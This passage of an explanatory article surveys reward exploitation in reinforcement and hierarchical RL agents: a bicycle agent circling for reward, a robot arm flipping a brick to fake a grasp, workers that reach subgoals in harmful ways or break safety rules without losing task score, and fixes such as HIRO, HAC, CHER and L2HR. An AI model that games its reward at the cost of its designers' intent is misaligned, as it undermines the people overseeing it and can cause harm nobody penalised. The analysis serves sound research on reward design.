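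Their theorem implies a fix, which is to subtract as much reward when the agent retreats as it earns when it approaches. Without discounting, a full circle then earns nothing, as with the inner-product reward in the loops calculated earlier. Randløv and Alstrøm went on to solve the combined problem of balancing and reaching the goal.

An agent that circles near the start is probably short of skill as well as exploiting the reward. A perfect maximiser would ride almost all the way to the goal and circle there, because a bicycle that rides straight at the goal gets closer on every step, while one that circles gets closer on only about half of them. In *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, Cook mentions an earlier reinforcement learning bicycle, apparently this one, that took 1,700 practice rides and still couldn't ride in a straight line. Such an agent would ride in curves under almost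 any reward.

### A brick turned over instead of lifted

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another within 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. A reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise taught the arm nothing, because random movements almost never stack anything. Popov and colleagues therefore added rewards for the stages along the way:

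| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

"Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation" reports several unexpected failures in designing rewards for a brick-stacking robot arm. In one, the arm flipped the brick over because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. The paper doesn't specify the point, but one on the underside, for example, would rise when the brick turned over. The arm earned credit for a grasp it hadn't made, and the flip did nothing for the stacking task. The paper also says of its lifting reward that a brick can be 3 cm up only if the arm is holding it, which is safe to assume only if the height is measured from the right point. Choosing a better point would close the loophole, but the paper doesn't describe the fix.

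Another failure was a harmful arrival. The arm did complete the grasping stage, but it held the brick in a way that made the next stage, stacking, impossible.

Sometimes the arm also held on to the brick and didn't stack it, because the reward for grasping would stop before the reward for stacking began. With the values in the table, holding on is a poor choice. Successful agents scored over 100 in an episode of 150 steps, so the reward evidently accrues on every step. Holding the brick for the whole episode would earn at most 37.5, while stacking it by step 50 would earn about 100. But the arm has to give up 0.25 per step for a moment first, much like the worker that has to move away from its subgoal to get round a wall. (The values may have been different when Popov and colleagues saw this failure.)

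The main fix was to add rewards that vary smoothly with distance. One of them rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm brings the held brick closer to its place on the other brick. The arm learned the whole task with these rewards added, but got only as far as grasping with the three fixed rewards alone. The trained policies stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

Popov and colleagues also found that the plain stacking reward was enough, without intermediate rewards, when they started each training episode somewhere along a successful run by an earlier controller. This leaves no partial reward to exploit, but it requires a controller or person that can already do the task.

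### A worker that died on the way to the key

In a series of screenshots from Montezuma's Revenge, h-DQN's worker hits a skull on the way to the key. The manager then chooses the ladder at the bottom right, the key again, and the door at the top right, and the worker reaches each in turn.

The first attempt served neither the subgoal nor the task, but the later ones served both, since the game gives 100 points for the key and 300 for the door. Nothing here suggests that the worker exploited its reward. It may have hit the skull because of a random move rather than a mistake. Kulkarni and colleagues recorded the run with an exploration rate of 0.1, so the agent acted at random about a tenth of the time.

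### Holding one of FuN's goals fixed

Vezhnevets and colleagues tested how FuN's worker responded to different directions. They recorded the goals that the manager issued while playing the submarine game Seaquest, then gave the worker one of them as a constant input for a whole episode. They averaged the images of the submarine to map where it spent its time. Different goals sent it to different areas, and one made it surface for air.

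Another experiment used a water maze, where the agent has to find a hidden platform in a round pool. Each random goal was held fixed for 200 steps, and the worker followed a different path for each one.

These tests show that the worker responds to its goals, but not that it follows them well. Vezhnevets and colleagues don't report the cosine reward it earned, and a map of positions doesn't show how fast it moved. FuN's worker also receives the task reward, so it could have learned from the game's score to surface for air. In normal play the goal changes at every step, so an episode with a single goal is unusual for the worker.

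FuN's distinct behaviours for different goals didn't give it an advantage in Seaquest, where a network without a hierarchy was among the best performers. In the water maze, FuN did better than that network. It searched for the platform on its first trial, then swam in a circle at the platform's distance from the centre and found it every time. Circling was an efficient way to do this task, although the path alone could look like the bicycle's failure.

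Vezhnevets and colleagues also looked for FuN's subgoals in Montezuma's Revenge. For each goal, they found the later state that best matched its direction, and counted how often they selected each state. The most frequent ones included the ladder and the key, roughly where Kulkarni and colleagues had placed subgoals by hand. Because the method always finds a best match, however poor, it is better evidence of which goals the manager set than of whether the worker followed them. In this case the agent made progress on the task, scoring up to 2,600 and visiting several rooms.

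### Director's subgoals as pictures

Director's world model can turn the manager's goals into images. Hafner and colleagues used these images to compare the goals with what the worker did.

In a task that required a simulated humanoid to walk, the manager set an extended pose with open arms as the goal, and the worker responded with energetic forward jumps. Hafner and colleagues describe the jumps as effective at moving the robot forward, so they served the task as the reward defined it, though someone who wanted the robot to walk might object. The pictures don't establish whether the goal included jumping, because a goal vector can include velocity, which a still image doesn't show. The worker may have followed the goal closely or found its own way to match the pose.

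In Pong, the manager set subgoals that showed a higher score on the display at the top of the screen, and the worker reached them by outplaying its opponent. This served the task because the subgoal was almost the same as the task. It is also slight evidence against the easy-feature problem, since the score takes up little of the screen and the worker could have matched everything else and ignored it. Hafner and colleagues often saw the manager leave the details to the worker in this way when the worker could learn the task easily.

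A manager can also set a side effect of success as the subgoal. In a maze where collecting an object teleports the agent, the manager set the image of the teleport animation as the subgoal. This worked because the worker had to collect the object to see the animation. It would fail in an environment where something else could trigger the same animation.

In another example, a worker matched only part of its goal. The task was to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, and the manager's goals showed the good objects against particular wall textures. The worker reached the objects whatever the walls looked like. Hafner and colleagues regard this as a strength, since the worker concentrated on what it could achieve. That is fair here because the walls didn't matter to the task. But LEXA's agents also matched what was easy to achieve, and they didn't move the objects.

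### Exploitation or lack of skill

None of these sources reports how often the behaviour occurs. Popov and colleagues trained ten agents for each condition but don't say how many flipped the brick, and they show the failures in a video. The h-DQN screenshots come from a single test run, and the Director pictures come from a few episodes per environment. Selection can bias these examples in either direction, because researchers choose some episodes to illustrate a success and others because the failure is striking. A worker that crawls or stops just short looks like any other poorly trained agent, so this kind of failure may be common but unreported.

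Randløv's article avoids part of this problem by plotting the path of every ride in a training run, so readers can see how typical a behaviour is, at least within that run. In the first 151 rides, the bicycle never got further than 7 metres.

A typical behaviour can have several causes. In *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Rafati and Noelle (2018) trained an ordinary agent, without a manager, in a four-room grid. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching a key and 40 for then reaching a lock. It reached the key and got stuck nearby, which they attribute to the high reward there. But the agent's observations didn't include whether it already had the key, so it may have gone back for a reward it had already collected.

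### Logging subgoals and task return together

To separate these explanations in a manager-worker system, an experimenter can record two things for every episode: whether the worker reached its subgoals, and how much task reward the system earned. Each combination narrows down what happened:

| | High task return | Low task return |
|---|---|---|
| **Subgoals reached** | The system works as intended | The worker caused damage, or the manager chose poor subgoals |
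| **Subgoals missed** | The manager compensates, or the subgoals weren't needed | The worker lacks skill, stops short on purpose, or has unreachable subgoals |

Recording the subgoal reward as well helps with the bottom right cell, because an unskilled worker usually collects little of it. It would have helped in HIRO's cosine experiment too. For the top right cell, the experimenter could give the same subgoals to a worker that also receives the task's penalties. If the task return rises, the original worker's route or final state was the problem.

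The measure of success has to be independent of the worker's reward. If Popov and colleagues had used the faulty reference point to decide whether their arm had lifted the brick, every flip would have counted as a success.

Subgoal success and task success also have to be compared within each episode. Suppose a worker reaches its subgoals in 50% of episodes and the system completes the task in 50%. These averages would be the same whether the task succeeded every time the worker reached its subgoals or failed every time.

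Rafati and Noelle plot three measures for their manager-worker system in the four-room task: the worker's success at reaching subgoals, the average task return and the share of episodes in which the agent solved the task. These are separate averages, so they don't show whether the worker reached its subgoals in the episodes the agent failed. The system solved more than 90% of episodes early in training and all of them after about 40,000 episodes. This limitation matters little once the system solves every episode, because no subgoal can have prevented success.

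However, this is weak evidence about workers that ignore the task. Rafati and Noelle's worker gets $-1$ per step until it reaches its subgoal, or the task reward if that is lower. Bumping into a wall has a task reward of $-2$, so the worker's own reward discourages it.

In one set of Montezuma's Revenge results, the task return is averaged over 1,000 episodes and the worker's success over 100,000, so the two curves can't be matched. Kulkarni and colleagues also plot the task reward and each subgoal's success rate during training, but again don't pair them by episode. When the subgoal is to reach the key, the two measures partly overlap, because reaching it also scores 100 points in the task.

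The paired data would take almost no extra work to collect. To train its manager, h-DQN already stores each subgoal, the task reward earned while the worker pursued it, and the state in which the worker finished. An experimenter would only have to add an episode number and the final task return, to include damage that shows up later in the episode.

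## Experiments on whether the manager makes up for the worker

A worker that earns subgoal rewards without serving the task may do little harm if its manager adapts to it. The manager learns from the task reward, so in principle it can learn which subgoals increase that reward with its worker.

HIRO and HAC train their managers largely on stored experience, though, and its records of what a subgoal led to can go out of date as the worker changes during training.

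### How HIRO corrects old records

HIRO's correction for a stored window works like this:

1. It takes the recorded states and actions, the subgoal and the total task reward.
2. It lists ten candidate subgoals: the original, the change in position and pose that the worker actually achieved, and eight random ones centred on that achieved change.
3. For each candidate, it computes what the current worker would do in each recorded state.
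4. It picks the candidate whose actions come closest to the recorded ones, and trains the manager as if it had set that subgoal.

In symbols, the new subgoal is the candidate $\tilde g_t$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1}\lVert a_i-\mu(s_i,\tilde g_i)\rVert_2^2$$

where $a_i$ is a recorded action, $\mu$ is the current worker's policy and $\tilde g_i$ is the candidate, adjusted at each step to keep its target in the same place.

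Suppose the manager once asked for 4 metres, the worker covered 2, and the ant reached an apple. If the worker still covers 2 metres when asked for 4, the original subgoal should fit best, and HIRO leaves the record unchanged. If the worker has improved and now covers the full distance, the same actions fit a request for 2 metres, so HIRO changes the record. In both cases, the manager learns about its current worker, including the worker's habits. HAC would record a request for 2 metres in both cases, because that is how far the worker went.

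Nachum and colleagues tested an approach similar to HAC's. In one variant of HIRO, they replaced each old subgoal with a random one near the change that the worker had achieved. They meant this to imitate FuN's manager training, and did not change the worker's distance reward.

| Manager's training | Gather | Maze | Push | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal that fits the current worker's actions (HIRO) | 3.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
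| Subgoal near the achieved change | 0.41 | 0.0 | 0.56 | 0.01 |

The variant lacked HAC's other safeguards, so it isn't a test of HAC. But on these tasks, a manager did far worse when it was trained on the assumption that the worker roughly follows the subgoals it is given.

*Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) points out that once HIRO changes a subgoal, the record no longer provides a direct training target for the original one. If a request for 4 metres led the ant to a bomb and HIRO changes the request to 2, the manager learns that asking for 2 metres is a bad idea. It learns nothing directly about what would happen if it asked for 4 metres now, although that may be its next request.

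A more standard correction keeps the original subgoal and weights each record by the probability that the current worker would take the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the old worker would. For a ten-step window, the weight is the product of ten such ratios, one for each step. If each ratio is 1.5, the weight is about 58, and if each is two thirds, it is about 0.02. A few records then dominate the training, and Nachum and colleagues found that the method did not work well in practice.

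### No correction, and a frozen worker

HIRO also did quite well without the correction, so a changing worker doesn't always prevent the manager from learning. The correction did make a significant difference in the harder tasks, Ant Push and Ant Fall.

In another variant, Nachum and colleagues trained the worker on random subgoals for 2 million steps, froze it, and then trained only the manager. This should make the worker's behavior as easy as possible for the manager to learn, because the worker no longer changes or explores. This was the only variant that beat HIRO on Ant Gather, but it did worse than HIRO on the harder navigation tasks.

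They explain that those tasks need different movements at different stages, and that a worker can learn these only if it keeps training as the ant reaches new places. Ant Gather, by contrast, is much the same everywhere. As the earlier theory implies, if no subgoal makes the frozen worker push a block properly, the manager can't get the block pushed. The frozen worker probably lacked skill rather than exploiting its reward, but a manager would face the same limit either way.

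*SCOPE* (2025) uses a similar order of training for tasks in text environments. It trains the worker first, then combines it with a learned model of the environment to simulate what each subgoal would lead to. In this simulation, the manager learns to reach the final goal in few subgoals. The manager therefore learns with the same worker it will later direct, but its training can't give that worker new skills.

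### How HAC tests subgoals

HAC's corrected records contain only subgoals that the worker reached, so none of them covers a subgoal more than $H$ steps away. The manager therefore has no data on distant subgoals and can greatly overestimate their value. Levy and colleagues found such overestimates when they removed HAC's tests, and these explain why the upper levels kept setting unreachable subgoals.

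The tests work as follows:

1. After the manager chooses a subgoal, HAC decides with a probability of 0.3 to test it.
2. The worker pursues the subgoal for up to $H$ steps without any exploratory noise.
3. If it misses, HAC stores an extra record with the original subgoal, a reward of $-H$ and a discount factor of zero.

HAC also limits value estimates to between $-H$ and 0, so a subgoal that always fails its tests ends up with the lowest possible value.

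A subgoal that a perfect worker could reach but the current one can't gets both kinds of record. Suppose its value with a perfect worker is $-3$, $H$ is 25, and a tenth of its records are failed tests. Its estimated value then settles at about $0.9\times(-3)+0.1\times(-25)=-5.2$. The manager becomes less likely to choose this subgoal but doesn't rule it out, which leaves room for the worker to improve.

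Levy and colleagues also tried penalising every miss, including those during noisy exploration. This version did significantly worse than HAC. They think the manager learned to set subgoals too close, because noise makes distant subgoals harder to reach. Finishing the task then requires a longer series of subgoals, which takes more time to learn.

The tests teach the manager to avoid subgoals where the worker stops outside the tolerance, but a worker that reaches a subgoal by breaking something still passes. *HERAKLES* (2025) has a similar limitation. It trains an estimator on the worker's recent attempts and offers the manager only subgoals that the worker is likely to achieve, so it would still offer a subgoal that the worker reliably achieves in a harmful way.

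Srivastava and Jerath object that hindsight corrections treat only the symptoms of a changing worker, by making it appear stable to the manager.

### Giving the manager a share of the worker's reward

When a subgoal leads to a poor result, the manager can't easily tell whether the subgoal was bad or the worker failed to reach it. Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, address this by changing what the manager maximises:

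$$\eta_m'=\eta_m+\lambda\,\eta_w$$

Here $\eta_m$ is the expected task return, $\eta_w$ is the worker's expected subgoal return and $\lambda$ is a small weight. During training, the manager's output feeds directly into the worker's networks, so the gradient indicates how to shift a subgoal so that the worker can get a higher return from it. The worker's reward is unchanged and still doesn't include the task.

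They compared this system, called CHER, with an otherwise identical one that had $\lambda=0$, training each ten times. On Ant Gather, CHER reached a maximum return of 4.10, compared with 3.04. In a traffic task, where automated cars try to prevent stop-and-go waves on a highway, it reached 4,546 against 3,852. In Ant Maze, the two systems did about equally well when the ant only had to walk straight ahead, but CHER learned to reach the harder targets several hundred thousand steps sooner. (These scores aren't comparable with those in the HIRO paper. Kreidieh and colleagues' own version of HIRO did far better on Ant Gather than the original, and they don't know why.)

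The results for different weights on Ant Gather show that a worker can get better at meeting its subgoals without any noticeable benefit to the task. With a small weight $\lambda$, the worker earned more subgoal reward, but task performance hardly changed. A moderate weight slowed learning at first but later led to better task performance. A large weight slowed or stopped training, and did not raise the worker's reward much above what it earned with the best weight.

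Large weights may fail partly because the manager's share of the worker's losses can exceed the reward at a distant subgoal. The ant in the earlier example walks 0.5 units per step and loses 22.5 in total on the way to a subgoal 5 units away. It would lose nothing if the subgoal were its current position. If an apple worth 1 is at the distant subgoal, a manager with $\lambda=0.01$ loses only 0.225 by sending the ant there. With $\lambda=0.1$ it loses 2.25, so it does better to leave the ant where it is.

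CHER also reduced how much the worker's policy changed during training, which makes the manager's problem more stable. Kreidieh and colleagues prove a bound on how much the results of a subgoal can change when the worker changes slightly, but the bound grows exponentially with the length of the window. The proof also assumes that the worker gives every action some minimum probability, whereas their workers are deterministic apart from exploration noise.

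In one task, the researchers changed the worker's reward instead of relying on the manager to correct the worker's incentives. A two-legged robot had to dribble a ball, and the episode ended if it fell. With a plain distance reward, the worker could have stopped accumulating negative reward by falling. They added a constant large enough to make the reward always positive, so that the worker would lose future reward if it fell.

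CHER makes the manager favour subgoals that earn the worker a high reward, however the worker earns it. If the worker reaches a subgoal by knocking over the glasses, it still earns a high reward, which makes the manager favour that subgoal more.

### What the worker loses by not seeing the task reward

If managers fully made up for their workers' failures to serve the task, also giving workers the task reward would not help. Two papers measured how much it helps.

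Vezhnevets and colleagues trained a purely feudal version of FuN, whose worker received only the directional reward. It did worse than the full system but better than the three other altered versions in the same comparison. One of those three had no directional reward, and its manager learned from gradients passed back by the worker. Removing the worker's task reward thus seems to have hurt performance less than removing its directional reward, although the second change also altered how the manager learned.

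They also varied the weight $\alpha$ on the directional reward from 0 to 1 and always kept the task reward. On the Atari games Gravitar and Amidar, scores were clearly higher at higher weights. On other games, the best weight could be below 1.

Hafner and colleagues tested Director more broadly, on 20 visual control tasks, 55 Atari games and several 3D environments. Its standard worker receives no task reward, yet Director learned successfully across a wide range of these tasks. They then also gave the worker the task return, weighted at 0.5 against 1.0 for the goal return. This closed the remaining gap to DreamerV2, a strong non-hierarchical agent that shares much of Director's code. On the Atari games, this version's median score relative to human players was higher than DreamerV2's.

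The worker's habits may account for only part of that gap. Director's manager changes the goal every eight steps, and Hafner and colleagues note that this can hurt performance on tasks that need precise timing. They also suggest that the manager's goals may be too coarse to specify some details, which a worker with the task reward can fill in. The improvement therefore includes any gain from the worker making up for the manager's limitations.

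The gap was also measured on tasks that an agent without a hierarchy can learn. But in the three larger of Director's four ant mazes, where the only reward is for touching a distant object, neither DreamerV2 nor an agent with an added exploration bonus learned to succeed. Director learned to solve all four mazes with a worker that received only goal rewards. In these mazes, the benefit of the hierarchy far outweighed any loss from hiding the task from the worker.

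A worker trained only on the task reward can do even worse. On their ant tasks, Nachum and colleagues tried several versions of option-critic, a hierarchical system whose lower level learns from the task reward alone. None performed reasonably well, probably because it is hard to learn to walk from that reward.

### Costs that the manager's reward leaves out

All these measurements use the task score, so they can't detect harm that the task reward doesn't penalise. That reward also gives a manager no incentive to prevent such harm. Qian and colleagues measured this harm directly, in agents that choose from a fixed list of subtasks such as picking up an egg.

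Their method, L2HR, starts from written instructions. Some say which subtasks the agent should choose and in what order, and others say how it should carry them out. The language model GPT-4o turns these into two pieces of code:

- The worker's extra reward depends on the state, the current subtask and the action. L2HR adds it to the usual reward for progress on the subtask.
- The manager's extra reward depends on the state, the previous subtask and the next one. L2HR adds it to the task reward.

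GPT-4o writes eight candidates for each, and L2HR discards code that doesn't run. It trains the workers first and keeps those that still complete their subtasks. It then trains managers with these workers and keeps the pairs that earn enough task reward.

Two of the three test environments include a rule for the worker. In Rescue World, the agent collects and delivers supplies and must stay out of hazardous zones while carrying them. In iTHOR, a simulated household, the agent moves apples and eggs from a table to a sink and must keep away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg.

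Qian and colleagues compared L2HR with agents that had only the ordinary task and subtask rewards, and with a "flat" version whose extra reward could depend on the state and action but not on the subtask. They scored the policies with rewards they wrote by hand. The last column of the table is the reported total minus the scores for following the rules. This assumes that the total is a plain sum.

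| Environment | Extra reward | Score on the worker's rule | Policies with the best possible score on it | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | None | −16.5 | 0% | 79.0 |
| Rescue World | Flat | −2.6 | 62.5% | 78.4 |
| Rescue World | L2HR | −0.7 | 76.9% | 78.0 |
| iTHOR | None | −23.4 | 0% | 31.6 |
| iTHOR | Flat | −35.2 | 0% | 30.8 |
| iTHOR | L2HR | −3.8 | 75.0% | 27.2 |

In Rescue World, the agents without extra rewards repeatedly broke the safety rule but earned about as much task return as the others, so the problem would not have shown in their task scores. In iTHOR, L2HR's agents earned a slightly lower task return, so a manager trained on that return alone may even have had a small incentive to ignore the rules.

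The flat reward failed in iTHOR because the rule depends on what the agent is about to do. An agent walking past the stool to fetch an egg can be in the same position as one on its way to an apple. GPT-4o was asked to penalise closeness to the stool on the way, but without access to the subtask, it wrote code that applied the penalty only when the agent picked up or put down an object. As a result, the agents didn't learn to avoid the stool.

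Qian and colleagues didn't test a version in which only the manager's reward included the safety rule. Such a manager could reorder the subtasks but couldn't choose the worker's route. The closest evidence is Gorbov and colleagues' experiment, where safe subgoals alone didn't keep the ant away from the walls.

Thirty people also watched videos of the agents in Rescue World and in a cooking task, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the agents followed the instructions. In Rescue World, L2HR's agents averaged 4.64 overall and the flat version's 3.46, but their safety ratings were similar. The ratings differed mainly on the manager's rule to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another.

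The averages for L2HR and the flat version include only policies that completed the task. The 76.9% in Rescue World is 10 of 13 policies. L2HR had 24 candidates, so nearly half apparently failed before this comparison. All the tests ran in simulation, with subtasks the designers had defined in advance. The method also depends on someone thinking of the rule. If nobody had mentioned the stool, L2HR would have had no basis for penalising the worker for going near it.
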